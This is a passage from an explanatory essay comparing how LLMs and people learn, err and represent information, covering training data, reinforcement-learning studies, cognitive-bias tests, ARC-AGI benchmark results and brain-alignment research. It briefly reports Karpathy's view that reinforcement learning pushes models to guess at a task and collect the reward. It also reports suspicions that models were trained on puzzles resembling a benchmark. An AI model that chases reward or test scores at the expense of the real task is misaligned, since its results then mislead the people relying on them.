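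Patel objects that children imitate too. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures build up knowledge over generations. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from preparing the bait to making the meat safe, and nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters must copy their elders. Sutton accepts this but calls it a small addition to trial and error. He argues that nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. In the later interview, he says a child can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but has to discover how to make the sound.

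They also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give LLMs what they lack. Patel says that models trained this way have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and that they do seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a step in a proof follow from known rules, whereas those of an action in the physical world have to be learnt by trying it.

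Sutton is right that a model in ordinary use doesn't learn in the lasting way a person does. But he goes too far when he says that LLMs make no changes when something unexpected happens, because a model can detect an error in its working and try another approach within the same conversation. The new approach is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it. Javed agrees that new text changes a model's state, but wants the weights to change as well.

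The argument about imitation depends partly on which side of human thinking one wants to explain. Sutton says that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wants to know why people can go to the moon and squirrels can't. An LLM starts with the culture that separates people from squirrels, without the trial and error that people and squirrels share. Sutton and Javed founded a company called Oak Lab to pursue Sutton's plan, which is roughly the reverse. Such a machine would learn more like an animal, but its knowledge would come from its own experience, so it might end up with less in common with a human adult than ChatGPT has. Sutton wouldn't consider that a failure, because he treats biology as a source of ideas and not as a requirement.

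### How much does a child need to hear?

Patel and Sutton argue about the kind of data, but the difference in learning is clearest in the amount of text. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel recalls that Llama 3, a 2024 model, learnt from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. If a token is three-quarters of a word, Llama 3 learnt from about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

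Children also see, hear and touch things, and if we count this input, a 13-year-old has by one estimate received more than twice as much information as the model. At about one bit per character and four characters per token, 15 trillion tokens contain roughly 6 × 10¹³ bits. Cannell's estimate of 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, most of them from the eyes, implies about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ by the age of 13. But sight probably doesn't explain the gap in language, because children born blind also learn to speak and reason.

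Another reply is that children don't start from nothing. Karpathy points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It can't have learnt this by trial and error, so evolution must have built it in. He thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that people use little reinforcement learning for problem-solving. Here he disagrees with Sutton. Karpathy calls an LLM's training on text "crappy evolution", a rough substitute for the head start that animals inherit.

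Evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, though. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold 6 billion bits. The brain has 10¹⁴ connections, so even if DNA did nothing but describe them, it would have only one bit for every 17,000. Genes therefore can't list the strength of each connection. Patel concludes that evolution gave us a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, whereas training on text puts knowledge into an AI directly.

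Karpathy agrees that the genes must hold a very compressed plan. But he thinks that training on text both teaches a network facts and develops circuits that let it learn from whatever is in its context window. He suspects that the facts hold models back, because models rely on them too much when the input is unfamiliar. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

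Patel uses a calculation to show how differently a model learns from its training and from its context window. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits for each token it saw in training, but about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the information in the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the information in the context window to working memory.

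Evolution's head start therefore makes the 100,000-fold gap less surprising, but doesn't remove it. Genes have no room for a vocabulary, let alone for history or chemistry, so a child who learns these from so little data must have a better way of learning. The child and a model may still end up thinking alike about the things both have learnt, just as two people can reach the same understanding of calculus when one needs a single lesson and the other needs fifty.

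### What reinforcement learning changes

Karpathy says that reinforcement learning pushes LLMs to guess at the task behind a question and collect the reward, though this is an observation he doesn't support with an experiment. The clearest test of learning from results instead of human examples comes from the game of Go.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained two networks of the same design. One learnt to predict the moves of strong human players, and the other, AlphaGo Zero, learnt only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human moves, but it beat the other network within a day of training. It discovered some standard sequences that people have played for centuries, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced moves that human beginners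 meet in their first lessons. Training on results therefore led to some of the same ideas as human play, though in a different order, and to some new ones.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, an LLM has already learnt from human text when reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it made by rewarding a text predictor for correct answers without first showing it worked examples. During this training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its written reasoning became much longer and harder to read, and it mixed languages. Bilingual people do that too, so the mixing isn't especially alien. But the reward didn't require the reasoning to make sense to a reader, and the reasoning drifted away from the way people write. For the finished model, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language,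 which made the results slightly worse.

A change in how the reasoning reads doesn't have to mean new methods. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested models before and after reinforcement learning and gave them many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

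1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when they had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. Even a model that finds the right method only 2% of the time will almost certainly find it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made models more reliable at choosing methods they already had. Those methods came from training on human text.

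Liu, Diao and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both results may be right, because short training could mainly select among methods learnt from people, while longer training adds others. Neither study compared the models' methods with people's, so a mathematician might still find the new solutions ordinary.

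## Do today's AI systems fail where people fail?

Mistakes often reveal more about a method than correct answers do. A child who adds 36 and 59 and gets 85 has probably forgotten to carry, but the correct answer, 95, could come from any of several methods. Psychologists have long studied how people think by looking at their errors, and researchers now give AI models many of the same tests.

A model that makes the same mistake as people may have learned it from human writing. The task may also be one that would lead any system with limited resources to make that mistake, or the network's design may happen to share a weakness with the brain. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to change one factor and keep the others fixed, for instance by training the same network on different data. That is expensive with a large model, so most researchers change the test instead.

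### Remembering the latest value

People who memorise several similar lists get worse at recalling the newest one, because the old lists interfere with it. Psychologists call this proactive interference. In 1957 Benton Underwood compared many earlier studies and found that people remembered about three-quarters of a list a day later if it was the only one they had learnt, but less than a quarter if they had already learnt many others.

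*Unable to Forget* (2025) gave a similar test to LLMs with between 0.6 billion and over 600 billion weights. Each model read a stream of updates, such as "paint: blue, fruit: pear, paint: green", and then had to give the latest value of each item. The right answers came just before the question, but accuracy still fell towards zero as the number of updates grew, and the models typically gave an older value of the right item. The decline was roughly logarithmic, which means that accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. If a model scored 90% with ten updates and 80% with twenty, one would expect 70% with forty. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped little. Some could describe a good strategy but failed to follow it.

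The paper concludes that resistance to interference in LLMs closely parallels human working memory. The task itself can't be the cause, because a simple program does it perfectly by deleting each old value when a new one arrives. An LLM can't delete anything from its context window. It retrieves information through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight according to how well it matches what the model is looking for. Suppose the latest value of "paint" gets 20 times the weight of each of n older values. Its share of the total is then

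20 / (20 + n)

With 5 older values the share is 80%, with 20 it is 50%, and with 200 it is 9%. Real models are more complicated, but this shows how old values could outweigh a new one even if human text played no part. Training a network of the same design only on made-up updates would test this directly. If it still mixed up old and new values, human writing couldn't be the reason.

The limit also differs in size from ours, since an LLM can repeat a page of random digits that appears only once in its context window. A model that can run code could also write a short program to track the latest values, as a person might track them in a notebook.

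### Which colour goes with which shape

The closest match between people and models involves pictures. People easily find a green letter among red ones, however many there are. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer as the number of letters grows, because no single feature marks the target and people have to check which colour goes with which shape. If they see the picture only briefly, they sometimes report a combination of colour and shape that wasn't there.

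Vision-language models take in both pictures and text. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell and colleagues (2024) gave several of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same kinds of search. The models did well when one feature marked the target, but when only a combination of features marked it, they made more errors as the number of objects grew. They counted small numbers of objects accurately but not large ones, and they did better when the objects looked different from one another.

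Frankland and Griffiths co-wrote the paper, and its results fit Frankland's theory that any mind which reuses its codes will confuse similar things. If the theory is right, the errors come from the task combined with a way of coding that brains and networks share. Human text is an unlikely cause, since people rarely write about mistaking red Ls for green ones. Researchers could test the theory by training two networks on the same pictures, one with shared codes for colour and shape and one with a separate store for each object. Only the first should make the errors people make, and it should be better at handling combinations that were not in its training pictures.

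People deal with the problem by looking at one object after another, which takes longer but usually gives the right answer. The models seem to be much worse at this. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) compared people with vision-language models on judging geometric figures, counting objects and mentally rotating shapes. The models were least accurate on the versions that took people longest.

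Models do better when they are made to examine a picture step by step. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) drew lines across each picture and told the models to scan it row by row. In searches of three-dimensional scenes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 80% to 86%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in words, without changing the picture, was not enough. This suggests that part of the weakness is in how the models examine a picture, which developers can change without giving up shared codes.

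These figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Later models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can treat the length of that reasoning as a counterpart to human response time. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) does this with classic search tasks. If a model's reasoning gets longer with each added object while its accuracy stays high, the model is probably handling the difficulty as people do.

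### Conclusions that sound true

Many people accept the argument "All flowers have petals, roses have petals, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which would also be true if roses were paper decorations with petals. People also tend to reject valid arguments when they don't believe the conclusions.

Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same bias in LLMs. They compared people with several models on three tasks. In the easiest, judging whether one sentence follows from another, both did well and the content made little difference. In the second, whether an argument's conclusion was believable strongly affected both. When the researchers used nonsense words, so that the conclusion was neither believable nor unbelievable, people and models both leaned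 slightly towards calling the arguments valid, but their answers still depended partly on the logic.

The third task was the Wason selection task, which asks which cards you must turn over to check a rule. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Most people choose D and 3, but the right answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. People do much better with a familiar rule, such as "anyone drinking beer must be an adult". The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but the content of the rule affected them even more than it affected people.

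Models could have learnt this bias from people's bad arguments. But a system that had never seen a bad argument might acquire it too, because believable conclusions are more often correct, and relying on belief is sensible when one's logic is unreliable. Suppose that 80% of the arguments with believable conclusions that a system meets are valid, and that its own check of the logic is right 75% of the time. When the check says that such an argument is invalid, the probability that it is nevertheless valid is

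(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 57%

The system should therefore ignore its own check and accept the argument. If the check were right 95% of the time, the probability that the argument is valid would be only 17%, and the system should reject it. On this account, anyone who isn't sure of the logic will be biased, and the bias will shrink as reasoning improves. That would explain why the bias was small in the easiest task.

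*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that models represent "valid" and "plausible" as two directions in their internal activity that are close together. Pushing the activity towards "plausible" made models more likely to call an argument valid. Models in which the directions were closer showed more bias, and separating the directions reduced it. This is strong evidence about how the bias works inside a model, but not about where it came from. To find that out, one could train a network on artificial text that contains ordinary facts and only valid arguments. If the bias still appeared, the model couldn't have copied it from human fallacies.

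### Rare answers

Some failures seem much less human. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tried to predict such failures from how developers train LLMs. They compared the failures to back pain, which people get partly because they use their bodies in ways they didn't evolve for. An LLM first learns to predict text from the internet, so the researchers expected LLMs to do better when the right answer is a common string of words, even in tasks where its probability shouldn't matter.

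One test used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding it only requires counting back, which works equally well for an ordinary sentence and a jumble of words. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The models also did worse on rare versions of common tasks.

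OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it the same kinds of test. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But on the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

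Because the prediction succeeded, training on text is the best explanation. A researcher could confirm it by training two copies of a network on texts in which different sentences are common, then checking whether each copy decodes its own common sentences better. But people make similar errors. When a model turns an odd message into a familiar one, expectation overrides evidence, as it does when people accept a conclusion because it is believable. Proofreaders also miss errors because they see the word they expect. However, a person who decodes a message on paper one letter at a time has no reason to care whether the message is likely, whereas writing out the steps did not fully prevent this kind of error in o1.

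Neither paper covers the models of 2025 and 2026. Many of those can write a program to decode the cipher, and the program will work equally well whether or not the decoded text makes sense. A fair comparison would have to specify whether the people and the models can use tools.

### An alphabet in the wrong order

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on many such puzzles. It might have worked out the rule, or it might have relied on the millions of times the alphabet appeared in order in its training text.

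Researchers tried to separate these explanations by changing the alphabet. For example, in an alphabet that begins t c m r z f, if t c m r changes to t c m z, then c m r z should change to c m r f. The rule is the same as in the normal alphabet, but the strings are unfamiliar. In *Response*, a reply to the original study, Hodel and West (2023) tested people and GPT-3 on altered puzzles and found that GPT-3's success didn't carry over.

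Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They shuffled the alphabet to different degrees and also replaced the letters with symbols. On simple puzzles, people did about as well with these altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. The gap was smaller on more complex puzzles, because people and models both did badly even with the normal alphabet. They also tested people and models on picking the story that best matched an example. Changing the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

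In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models could work out the analogy but couldn't count. To find the letter after z in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to locate z in a list and move one place along. In their tests, GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people did when it could write and run code, and did significantly worse without code.

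This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, since it had to put the rule into its program. It doesn't make the model's failure more human, because the people didn't need code to find the next letter in a short list. Both sides can be right if they are describing different parts of the task. Researchers could test this by giving the model a list that states each letter's successor, so that it doesn't have to count. If it then solved the puzzles without code, counting would be the model's only difficulty.

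This evidence all concerns models that were already old by 2025. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples of how grids of coloured squares change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The puzzles differ from letter strings, but these scores make it hard to maintain that LLMs can't apply an abstract rule to unfamiliar material.

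### A model that predicts people

Researchers can also train a model to make human errors, instead of looking for them in ordinary LLMs. Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built their model, Centaur, by further training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments and more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people. The experiments included gambling, memory tests and learning by trial and error.

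Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the specialised models psychologists had written for that task. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option, which it couldn't have done by memorising answers. Binz and his colleagues hope such a model will help psychologists develop theories and try out experiments before recruiting volunteers.

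Critics object to the claim that Centaur captures human thinking. A model could predict people's answers without thinking as they do, just as a good teacher who knows a child's method can predict which sums the child will get wrong without using that method. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks in which people have well-known limits. It could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. They could also get it to give a response time of one millisecond, which no nervous system could achieve.

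The criticism is convincing about process. A model that shared our working memory would forget the digits without being trained on data about people forgetting them. Centaur's record is still useful because it shows that people's choices contain more regularity than the older theories captured. To support the stronger claim, Centaur would have to predict how people fail in a kind of experiment unlike any in its training, particularly one where an ordinary LLM would succeed.

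### Strange intelligence

Models therefore share some human errors, make others that few people would make, and succeed at things that people can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect this mixture to last. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mechanisms. An LLM that adds correctly by rotating points around circles is outwardly familiar but inwardly strange.

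They mainly argue against the idea that all minds can be ranked on one scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, then human-level AGI, then superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general if it covers more kinds of goals and environments. There are many kinds of both, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. Any overall score would depend on the weights chosen, and different but equally reasonable weights would give a different ranking.

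Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in making sense of cluttered pictures, while a person scores 50 and 95. If mathematics has weight w and pictures have weight 1 − w, the AI comes out ahead only when

90w + 20(1 − w) > 50w + 95(1 − w)

which means when w is more than about 0.65. Nothing about the AI or the person tells us what w should be. With thousands of abilities there would be thousands of weights to choose.

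Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that "human-level" is a poor standard. People once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect and changed their minds after machines achieved it. Humans are also good at some things and bad at others. We learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and a test of what humans do well would be unfair to a dolphin. They don't accept IQ as a solution either. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, but a model can get a high score without having them.

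Chilson and Schwitzgebel show that a single scale depends partly on how we choose to weight different tasks. But if one system does better than another at every task, it ranks higher whatever the weights. A single scale is also more useful when abilities rise and fall together, because most reasonable weights then give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single number loses a lot of information if these correlations are weak. Researchers need to measure how strong the correlations are among AI systems, and the answer may change as the systems improve.

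They argue that a single test result, whether a bizarre error or a brilliant success, can't show whether an AI has general intelligence. People are fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This is fair, but it also makes their own forecast hard to refute. They expect people to keep an advantage at some things for as long as AI has a different design, but they don't say which things, so the loss of any particular advantage wouldn't refute the forecast. It would become doubtful only if researchers kept looking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and stopped finding them.

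### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are an organised search for such tasks. François Chollet, who created them, wants to measure how well a system deals with something new, so he leaves out language and specialist knowledge. Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of small games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Human testers solved every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

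Those two results don't use the same measure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that an AI's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who were new to the game, so an ordinary person who took twice as many actions on every level would also score only 25%. The formula exaggerates the gap between people and AI but doesn't account for all of it, because an AI that solved most levels in five times the human figure would have scored several per cent.

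The gap then closed quickly. The first column of figures in the table shows results from the standard setup that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, uses to compare models. The second shows results when the model could use its developer's own tools for managing a long task.

| Model and date (2026) | Standard setup | Developer's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5, April | 0.43% | – |
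| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from a revision of Chollet's paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at the launch with 0.37%. The GPT-5.5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

In July the commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how a model that could refute a mathematical conjecture could do so badly at games he found fairly easy. He considered its score of 7.8% scandalously low by human standards, though scandalously high compared with earlier models. If the trend continued, he noted, AI would master the test by the end of the year.

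Memory was part of the answer to his question. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol with only a few notes to go on. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the company measured a score of 38.3%. Chollet accepted general settings like these, which any customer can use, but not tools built for the test. Such tools can be misleading. With a hand-written one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the tool's makers had prepared for and 0% on one they hadn't.

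ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept compact notes in a kind of algebra that it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which actions to take next. With its developer's tools, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who finished them, and about half as many on average. This median is an easier standard than the one in the scoring formula. ARC Prize found that once the best models work out the rules of a game, they usually carry out the solution about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

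In the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off, 17.5% with a little reasoning and 62.7% with the most. Few people would play better without thinking than with a little thought. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or more than $190 a game even if it had included all 135 games in the benchmark. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

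The score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months on the same setup. Anyone who took the March score as a sign of a permanent difference between AI and people would have been wrong by September. A low score shows only that a difference exists on the day of the test. To argue that the difference will last, one needs to know its cause and have a reason to think developers can't remove it. The lack of memory between moves was a cause they could remove with two settings. A limit that follows from reusing codes, as in Frankland's theory, would be much harder to escape completely.

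The rise in scores is also weaker evidence than it seems that AI now learns as people do. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Developers of recent models also knew what the test looked like. The Decoder considers it plausible that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, though there is no sign that it used the actual ones. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of puzzle. If so, it would be the same problem as with the shuffled alphabet, on a larger scale. These results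 predate Astra, and testing it on Witness would show whether its gains extend to unfamiliar games.

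## Do artificial networks compute the way brains do?

People and AI models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so some researchers compare what happens inside them. They record people's brain activity during a task, give the same material to an artificial network, and measure how closely the network's activity corresponds to the brain activity. Networks have often scored well, and people cite the scores as evidence that AI works like a brain. The strength of that evidence depends on how researchers calculate the scores.

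### Predicting a brain's activity from a network's

Suppose a volunteer reads several hundred sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Blood flow rises a few seconds after neurons become active. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers work out how strongly each voxel responded to each sentence. They then give the same sentences to a language model and record the activity of the units in one of its layers.

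Next, they fit a regression for each voxel. This finds the weighted sum of the units' activity that comes closest to the voxel's responses:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the activity of the model's units, and the w's are weights that the researchers fit to the brain recordings. The language model itself doesn't change. When people listen to a continuous story, the regression also has to allow for the lag in blood flow. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), for example, uses the model's activity at eight delays.

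A regression with thousands of weights can fit almost any data, including random noise. Researchers therefore leave some sentences out of the fitting, use the fitted weights to predict the brain's responses to them, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

The last step allows for noise. Someone who reads the same sentence twice doesn't produce the same recording twice, because their attention wanders and the scanner is imprecise. No model could predict these variations. Researchers estimate the highest correlation that any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, and divide by it:

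score = correlation / noise ceiling

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) used this method to compare 43 models with three sets of brain recordings, two from fMRI and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. GPT2-xl, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored close to 100% on two of the sets, but the ceilings for those sets were correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17. The share of variation that a prediction explains is the square of the correlation, so a perfect score meant explaining about 10% of the variation in one set and 3% in the other. On the third set, GPT2-xl reached 32% of the 0.20 ceiling, a correlation of about 0.06.

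Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models with higher brain scores tended to predict the next word better. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction. Even untrained networks scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer design itself might resemble the brain.

### What the language scores measured

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, and these conclusions didn't hold up. The main problem was the choice of test sentences. In one set, volunteers had read short passages one sentence at a time. Brain recordings drift slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are alike whatever their content. If researchers fit the regression to the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and test it on the third, a model can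 do well just by representing the third sentence as similar to its neighbours.

To demonstrate this, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about words. It gave similar codes to sentences close together in the same passage, and unrelated codes to sentences from different passages. On tests of the original kind, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-xl or better. When the researchers held out whole passages for testing instead, its score fell to zero, and GPT2-xl's score fell too, but not to zero. Among models that take a word's context into account, those that predicted words better no longer had reliably higher brain scores.

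Simple measures also explained most of what remained. The researchers predicted the brain's responses from the position of the words or sentences and the rate at which words arrived. For the passages, they added GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. These measures accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-xl explained in each of the three sets. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained network explained, so its score is no evidence that the transformer design is brain-like. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and Song, 2024) had earlier traced the scores of untrained models to the length and position of sentences.

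Activity at many of the electrodes rises word by word as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence, so a measure of position may capture some real language processing. The three datasets are also small, with five to ten volunteers each. Hadidi and colleagues say that most studies of other recordings choose their test material properly, and that studies using longer stories often find a link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity.

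Even a reliable link wouldn't show that the brain predicts words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed that a network that learns to predict words may discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. The network could then fit the brain well because the brain uses those features for something other than predicting words.

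Some of the similarity depends on learning. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* matched individual parts of BERT, a Google language model, with language regions of the brain. The correspondence vanished when the researchers used an untrained copy of BERT.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard. A model had to predict the recordings better than simple measures and scrambled versions of its own activity did. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another, lose the right predictions when Jia removed a particular mechanism from its representation, and come close to the agreement among the brain recordings themselves. None of the 146 final comparisons met the standard. But Jia's tests may have been too insensitive to find much. The models' raw predictions correlated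 positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons. In one of the three main datasets, one person's brain failed a similar test as a model of another's, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence that it is unlike a brain.

### Networks that recognise pictures

The method came from research on vision. Schrimpf and colleagues describe how, across hundreds of image networks, those that recognised objects better also better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of human and monkey brains that responds to objects. Engineers who cared only about accuracy seemed to be producing better models of the brain.

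In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this trend had reversed, with image networks becoming worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex as they became more accurate. Maps of the neurons' activity showed that the networks relied on different features of the pictures, and the mismatch grew with accuracy. The match improved when the researchers trained networks to use the parts of a picture that people find informative. Making networks better at a task can therefore bring their solution closer to the brain's at first and take it further away later, because there is more than one way to recognise an object very accurately.

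In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected to the way networks are compared with brains. They pointed out that most comparisons use ordinary photographs, in which properties such as an elephant's shape and its skin texture appear together. A network that recognises skin texture could therefore predict the activity of a brain region that responds to shape. Separating the two requires a picture such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues tried this in 2019, people usually saw a cat, while standard networks tended to classify the picture as an elephant. Some later networks rely much more on shape.

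Bowers and his colleagues want researchers to judge networks by controlled experiments of this kind, which psychologists have used for decades. They say the networks explain few of the results. Their objection resembles the one about neighbouring sentences, because in both cases a model can predict brain activity from something that is merely correlated with what the brain responds to. Schrimpf and colleagues accept that any single model is surely wrong, and put more weight on trends across many models. That defence is weaker for vision now that the main trend has changed direction.

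### Do large networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. Pictures and sentences both come from the same world, so a network that handles either well may have to represent that world. If this is right, brains might represent it in much the same way.

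Their measure compares neighbours. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, each with a caption. For each photograph, one finds the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / 10

If three of the ten match, that photograph scores 0.3. The two networks' score is the average over all the photographs, and unrelated networks would get about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched vision networks better, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. They left open whether this was strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. They also acknowledged that AI developers often try to imitate human thinking, which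 could produce some of the agreement.

A more basic limitation is that the measure shows which things a network treats as alike, but not what the network does with them. Two systems could both group beaches together and then use that information in completely different ways.

If large networks and brains were converging on one representation, larger models should match the brain better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites conflicting evidence. In some studies, brain scores rose steadily with each doubling of model size. Another study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, because extra units can improve a regression's predictions by themselves. After this correction, the larger models did no better. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) finds that 3 billion weights are enough for a model to predict fMRI recordings about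 as well as larger models do.

More training doesn't always make models more like the brain either. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research that followed models through training on 300 billion tokens. Their similarity to the brain peaked at between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined, though the models kept learning long afterwards. The similarity rose with their mastery of the rules of language rather than their ability to use language to get things done. Larger models' estimates of how unexpected each word is are also worse at predicting how long people take to read it. For language, then, the hypothesis may describe an early stage of learning better than the abilities that make recent models useful.

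### Similar activity, different steps

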